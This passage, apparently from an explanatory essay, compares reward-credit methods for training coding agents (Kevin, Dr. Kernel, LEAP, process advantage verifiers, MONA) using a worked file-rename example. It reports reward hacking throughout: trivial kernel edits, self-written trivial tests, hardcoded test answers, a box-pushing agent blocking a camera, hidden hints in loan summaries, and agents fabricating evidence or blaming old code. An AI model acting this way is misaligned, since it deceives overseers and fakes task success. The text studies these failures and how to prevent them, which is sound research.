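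Liu and colleagues also changed how attempts are compared. Kevin's training compared all the attempts at a task with one another, which favours early ones. If four attempts each score 1, their discounted sums at γ = 0.4 are 1.62, 1.56, 1.4 and 1, although the kernels are equally good. *Dr. Kernel* compares first attempts only with other first attempts, second with second, and so on. It also leaves an attempt's own result out of the average, so that a rare success doesn't raise the average it is compared with. With that last change, the model did better at every attempt.

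Even when later scores counted toward the reward, the model often replaced a trivial part of the calculation and left the slow part alone, so the share of kernels at least 20% faster than PyTorch stopped rising after about 100 steps. In one case, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the processor's running time. The share of faster kernels rose again after the researchers rewarded kernels that did more of the total work and filtered out most of the trivial ones. *daVinci-kernel* (2026), which adopts the same credit method, notes that large speedups usually need coordinated changes over several attempts.

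Cheng and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a model rewarded only for its best or last kernel may write weak first attempts and rely on feedback to fix them. Their reward is a weighted average of the first score and the best score, plus a bonus for succeeding within two attempts. If the first score has a weight of 0.8, the run that scores 0, 0.8 and 1.5 earns 0.3 before any bonus. Training applies this reward mainly to the first attempt, so the later attempts mostly show what the first could lead to.

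*LEAP* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2026) ranks eight runs at the same task by how early they succeed. A run's reward is the number of runs it beats minus the number that beat it, all divided by seven. If one run succeeds at the first attempt, one at the second and six fail, the run that needed two attempts earns 5/7, or 0.71. If four succeed at the first attempt, three at the second and one fails, each run that needed two attempts earns −0.43. Training then discourages the whole run, including the repair that worked. When the reward is positive, earlier attempts receive a smaller share of it.

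In a direct comparison on 250 KernelBench tasks, Li and colleagues found correct kernels within three attempts for 80.8% of tasks. The *Dr. Kernel* method reached 80.4%, one task fewer, and single-attempt training reached 75.2%. Training over several attempts improved correctness, but the choice between these two credit rules hardly affected it. The comparison did not measure speed.

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the project closest to ordinary coding agents among these. Its agent edits files and runs checks in a long session, and the harness starts a new segment each time it summarizes the history. Half of each segment's reward is the final score of the run, and half is the change in score during that segment. A segment that breaks a working kernel loses reward for the drop in score but still gets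 credit if the run ends well.

This method found correct kernels for 73 of 100 simple tasks and 35 of 100 harder ones, compared with 66 and 19 for a reward based only on the final result. But the untrained model solved 71 and 34 with the same harness, so the reward may have contributed little on those tasks. Training made a larger difference on a second benchmark for Huawei's chips, where the trained model solved 23 of 33 tasks at one level and the untrained model solved 16. The paper does not test the progress half of the reward separately.

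### From failed drafts to revealing fixes

A failed first draft resembles a revealing fix because its value appears only later. But the draft is wrong, and the next attempt can throw it away. Kevin had to write a complete new program every time, so it carried forward mainly information, such as a compiler error. The `billing` rename, by contrast, is correct and has to stay in the code for the later repairs to work.

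Kevin also began each run with nothing, so a failed first attempt lost no earlier progress, whereas a revealing fix makes an existing measure worse. A fairer test of the credit rules compares two runs that both start with a working kernel scoring 0.8. One drops to 0 on the second attempt and reaches 1.5 on the third, while the other scores 0.8 all three times. The table shows how much credit the second attempt gets in each case.

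| Credit rule | Standing still | Dropping to 0, then reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.8 | 0 |
| Best score of the run | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.6 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Undiscounted sum, as in Liu and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Half final score, half change, as in Zhou and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.35 |

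The temporary drop earns the higher reward only under the best score of the run and the maximum with γ = 0.8. Under the setting that worked best for Kevin, the third attempt would have to score more than 2.8 to make the drop worthwhile. If the run continued at the same scores, a fourth attempt would reverse the result for the undiscounted sum, but no number of further attempts would reverse it at γ = 0.4. Kevin's results support giving earlier attempts credit for later success, but training with its best setting could still teach a model not to disturb working code.

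The rule also depends on a score that measures the real goal. If the score were the negative of the error count, the discounted sum for the `billing` rename would be −55.8, worse than the −8.2 for leaving the five import errors alone for five steps. Without the discount, the rename would still be worse, at −100 compared with −25. Kevin's sum counts the score again at every attempt, which potential-based shaping avoids.

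With a score like Kevin's, which is 0 until the program works, the rename carries no penalty, but at γ = 0.4 it receives only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the final score. Kevin's low discount factor suited runs of four complete programs rather than a long series of edits that depend on one another.

Cheng and colleagues also use a method that doesn't depend on passing credit backwards. When every attempt at a task fails, they turn one of the failed kernels and its error report into a new training task, and the model learns to repair the kernel. They mix in a small share of these tasks so that the model doesn't come to rely on feedback. A trainer could similarly start some `billing` runs just after the rename, with 40 errors showing. The agent would then practise finishing the repair, although it would still have to learn from other runs to make the rename.

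## Judging a step by its expected outcome

Kevin's training gave an early attempt credit for the scores that later attempts in the same run achieved. A trainer can also score a step by estimating how likely it is to lead to success, whatever happens in that run. The `billing` rename would then earn a good score if it made a complete repair more likely, even though it raises the error count from 5 to 40. One way to estimate this is to have a model try to finish the task many times from the same point and count the successes. Another is to ask an overseer, either a person or a second model, how useful the step will be.

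### Value and advantage

A process reward model is trained to score each step of an attempt, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished result. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance that the work so far will lead to a correct result. The rename is a correct step, but the chance of success after it depends on who has to finish the repair.

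Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built on the second sense. They worked on maths problems, where a state is the problem plus the steps written so far. The value of a state, V(s), is the probability that a given policy will reach the correct answer from there. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the policy has taken action a. The difference between them is the advantage:

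```
A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)
```

A step that raises the chance of success from 30% to 50% has an advantage of 0.2.

Setlur and colleagues reward this change because Q alone also gives a step credit for the position it started from. If a repair is nearly finished and has a 90% chance of success, rereading a file leaves the chance at 90%, so that step has a Q of 0.9 and an advantage of 0. Ranking steps by Q can also make a search that keeps only a few partial solutions drop the better step. In one of the paper's examples, a step from a promising state lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and a step from a poorer state raises it by 20, yet the search keeps the first step instead of the second.

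### Why the probability comes from a separate prover

The advantage depends on which policy continues the work. Setlur and colleagues take it from a second policy, the prover, and add it to the agent's own chance of success:

```
score = Q_agent(s,a) + α × A_prover(s,a)
```

The number α sets the prover's weight in the score. If the agent were its own prover, the score would be (1 + α)Q − αV. Because V is the same for every action the agent could take in a given state, training would favour the same actions as an outcome reward alone.

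Advantages are close to zero for a very weak prover, which fails from almost every state, and for a very strong one, which succeeds from almost every state. When the researchers used a strong prover's Q as the reward, the trained model only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

This score resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If training also credited each step with all the later advantages, the total would be the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start of that step, and the prover's ratings of individual steps would cancel out. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own advantage, so the prover can change which step training favours, and a bad prover can make training favour the wrong one.

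### Results on maths problems

The researchers trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict the prover's advantage, to avoid running the prover at every step. For each agent, they collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and ran about 20 continuations from each one.

They tested the method on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Using it to search over partial solutions was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the best with an outcome reward model, and took a fifth to two thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, it raised accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward and reached the same accuracy with a sixth to a fifth of the training samples. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2%.

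Provers of moderate strength worked best. One kind of prover makes K attempts and keeps the best, and in search, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. The 27-billion-parameter model searched better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it served as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both agents, although both soon became stronger than their prover.

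These gains are substantial, but they were measured on maths solutions, where no compiler can report 40 old mistakes after a correct step. Nobody appears to have tested the method on masked errors.

### The rename under different provers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the `billing` repair could go wrong, assuming that the final check requires a correct invoice, so a stub fails. A weak agent starts with a 10% chance of success because it sometimes finds the wrong calls by reading the code and then repairs everything. After the rename, it loses track of the 40 listed errors and succeeds only 5% of the time. A stronger prover might rarely work out that the file has the wrong name, but be good at clearing errors once the checker lists them.

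| Who finishes the repair | Chance before the rename | Chance after the rename | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak agent | 10% | 5% | −0.05 |
| The weak agent, best of four attempts | 34% | 19% | −0.16 |
| The stronger prover | 10% | 70% | +0.60 |
| A prover that nearly always succeeds | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The correct repair receives a penalty when it is scored by the weak agent's own estimate. Taking the best of four attempts, which worked well for Setlur and colleagues, makes that penalty three times as large. If p is the agent's chance of success in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This falls whenever p falls, so more attempts by the same agent can't turn the penalty into a reward, and the trainer needs a prover with different skills.

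With the stronger prover, the rename scores 0.05 + 0.60α, compared with 0.10 for doing nothing. The rename therefore scores higher when α is above about 0.08, and Setlur and colleagues used α values of 3 and 5 in their reinforcement learning. However, they warn that a prover gives conflicting signals if it ranks steps very differently from the agent. Here, training would push the agent towards a step that halves its success rate, and this would help only once the agent had learned to clear the 40 errors.

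Using a prover that nearly always succeeds would not lower the rename's score, but it would not lower the stub's score either, because the prover could remove the stub and still finish. If the final check accepted stubs, any prover that had learned to use them would succeed easily from the start. The estimate measures the chance of passing the check, so it cannot detect faults that the check misses.

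### How reliable the estimates are

Later work on maths has found the weak agent's problem in practice. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that on hard problems the model that completes the solutions rarely reaches the right answer even from a correct step, so the estimate is wrong. *SCAN* (2025) points out more generally that such labels measure what the completing model can do from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which an incorrect step can pass as correct because the model later corrects the mistake.

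Estimates from small samples are noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data with 16 continuations from each partial solution. If the weak agent's true chance of success halved after the `billing` rename, a comparison of 16 runs before and 16 after would still show it succeeding at least as often after the rename about 43% of the time. The rise from 10% to 70% would be clear even with so few runs.

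Li and colleagues trained a model to predict both the chance of success and how far to trust that prediction. When they used it to choose among 16 solutions to problems with images, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on average than with a standard process reward model. A trainer could use this approach to ignore small, uncertain drops like the one from 10% to 5%, but doing so would not correct a prover that really fails after the rename.

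Larger samples take a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* reports using about 23,040 GPU hours to run eight continuations from each of nearly a million maths steps, or about 80 seconds of GPU time per step. A coding agent would also have to edit files and run builds in every continuation.

An estimate based on a prover's success count would treat a software agent's lucky successes like any others. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning they succeeded through behaviour such as repeated regressions, blind retries or a lack of verification.

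*SWE-RM* (2025) studies models that score a software agent's work without running tests. It found that a scorer can be good at picking the best of several attempts and still be a poor training reward. For training, the scorer must also reliably separate good attempts from bad ones and give accurate probabilities, so that about 70% of the attempts it rates at 70% succeed. Training with a scorer built this way improved results by 3 points over training on test results. Accurate probabilities matter even more for an advantage, because the difference between two estimates can be mostly error.

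*SWE-World* (2026) observes that models giving only a yes-or-no answer about a final patch are hard to interpret and can be sensitive to long, noisy runs. Its own scorer writes a simulated test report before scoring the patch, so a reader at least has something to check.

Models can also learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes during training. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a model quickly learned to game a process reward model trained on human-labelled data. Their own reward model, trained without labels, resisted gaming better but did not prevent it completely. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), models learned to give short, conservative answers with little for the scorer to penalize. A coding agent could similarly learn to make small, safe edits and leave a blocking fault unfixed.

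### MONA: immediate reward plus approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a method that doesn't need to estimate success from trial runs. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and particularly reward hacking that takes several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA ignores all later rewards and trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

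```
immediate reward(s,a) + approval(s,a)
```

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

In the first step of the code experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve the problem. A second copy of the model rated whether each test's input was valid and its expected output correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers had told the agent to be a bad programmer because the model was already so good at such problems that training could improve it only a little.

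With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then a program that passed them but did badly on separate tests the agent had never seen. The trivial tests left the program's faults undetected. With MONA, the reward for the program no longer influenced how the agent wrote the tests. The agent received less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and used the same ratings and rewards for both, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

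MONA doesn't stop a trick that takes only one step. In some cases, the agent wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The `billing` stub also takes only one step, so an overseer would have to spot it and withhold approval.

### Approving a revealing fix

An overseer who understands masked errors can approve the rename, because the checker can now list the calls that need correcting, but one who watches only the error count disapproves. Under MONA, no later reward can make up for the resulting penalty.

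The immediate reward can cause the same problem. If it includes the change in the error count, the stub gets 40 points more than the rename, and the overseer's approval would have to outweigh that gap for the rename to score higher. Leaving the count out of the immediate reward avoids this.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. One step could cover the rename and all 40 corrections, which would hide the peak in the error count, but the overseer would have to judge 41 changes at once.

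*MONA*, a blog post on the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, discusses its limits, and readers raised others in the comments. One reader objected that training might produce actions that please the overseer without being useful. A developer of the method replied that an overseer who approved a wrong click would normally approve the correction next, and recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. For the rename, that result is the list of 40 errors, which would help an informed overseer but give an uninformed one a new reason to disapprove.

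### The cost in long-range planning

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. In 2025 the researchers therefore advised against using MONA for current systems and proposed it mainly for future ones whose plans people could not evaluate.

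This shouldn't be much of a problem for a simple revealing fix, because a programmer can explain its benefit in a sentence. It would be a bigger problem for a large reorganisation that leaves the project broken for days and eventually improves it for reasons the overseer can't yet follow.

The evidence for MONA is still thin. Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks that make reward hacking easy to see, and one commenter asked for tests on tasks where it isn't easy to see. A developer answered that the team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get ordinary multi-step training to work, and had since moved on to other projects.

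*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the simplest of the original experiments. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it can block the camera and score twice. In the data released with the original study, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath confirmed these figures from the data but did not repeat the full training.

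Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Most of these agents trained only once, for at most 3,072 steps instead of about a million, so they may have learned too little to cheat or to succeed. Nobody appears to have repeated the code experiment.

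### A capable prover or an informed overseer

The two methods differ in whether they use the outcomes of trial runs. A process advantage verifier is trained on them. Farquhar and colleagues don't allow approval to depend on them, because an agent can learn to influence whoever finishes the run. In another of their experiments, an agent had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. When approval was based on having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the agent learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of the summary.

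In theory, approval could be as good as the best prover. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer has to predict that reward, and can get it wrong in the same way as a weak prover.

For a project like `billing`, a prover is the better choice if the tests are good and runs take little compute, since it only has to repair masked errors, not explain them. If stubs can pass the tests, an overseer is safer, because a person or model who reads the code can still reject them. The overseer could also follow a rubric. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses rubrics to reward the steps of long software tasks, and a rubric could include whether the earlier check had been able to reach the code that now fails.

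### Evidence that an error is old

Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer judges it, but caution that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. A persuasive agent could describe any regression as an old fault. The overseer should therefore ask for independently reproducible evidence.

One check is to go back to the code as it was before the agent started, repair only the blocking fault, and run the checker there. Suppose the misnamed file is `biling.py` and `START` stands for the commit the agent began from:

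```
git worktree add ../original START
cd ../original
git mv biling.py billing.py
mypy .
```

The first command makes a separate copy of the original code. If the checker reports the same 40 errors in both this copy and the agent's version, the agent's other edits did not cause them. If the agent's version has 43 errors, the extra three need an explanation.

When the rename is the agent's only edit, the two versions are identical, so comparing them is uninformative. The agent could instead compare the rename with a different repair, such as leaving `biling.py` where it is and adding a one-line `billing.py` that imports everything from it. If a sixth file imports the misspelled `biling`, the rename would break that import and raise the count to 41, while the one-line module would leave it working and produce 40. The extra error would be a regression caused by the rename.

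Both repairs would produce the same misleading result if the agent had picked the wrong file. Suppose `biling.py` is an abandoned draft and the real module is missing. The checker would report 40 calls as wrong because they don't match the draft, even though they may be correct. The overseer would need other evidence that this is the right module, such as the project's version history or a test that produces a known invoice.

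The harness should run these checks itself and let the agent supply only the proposed repair, since agents sometimes fabricate evidence or blame old code without checking. The starting commit must stay the same throughout the run, or an agent could plant an error early and later claim it was already there.

Gathering this evidence takes one or two extra runs of the checker, far less work than the many complete repairs a prover needs. The method works best when the blocking repair is small enough to isolate. In the Bun port, breaking the circular dependencies meant moving code throughout the project, so repeating that repair on the original code would also repeat any mistakes made in the move.
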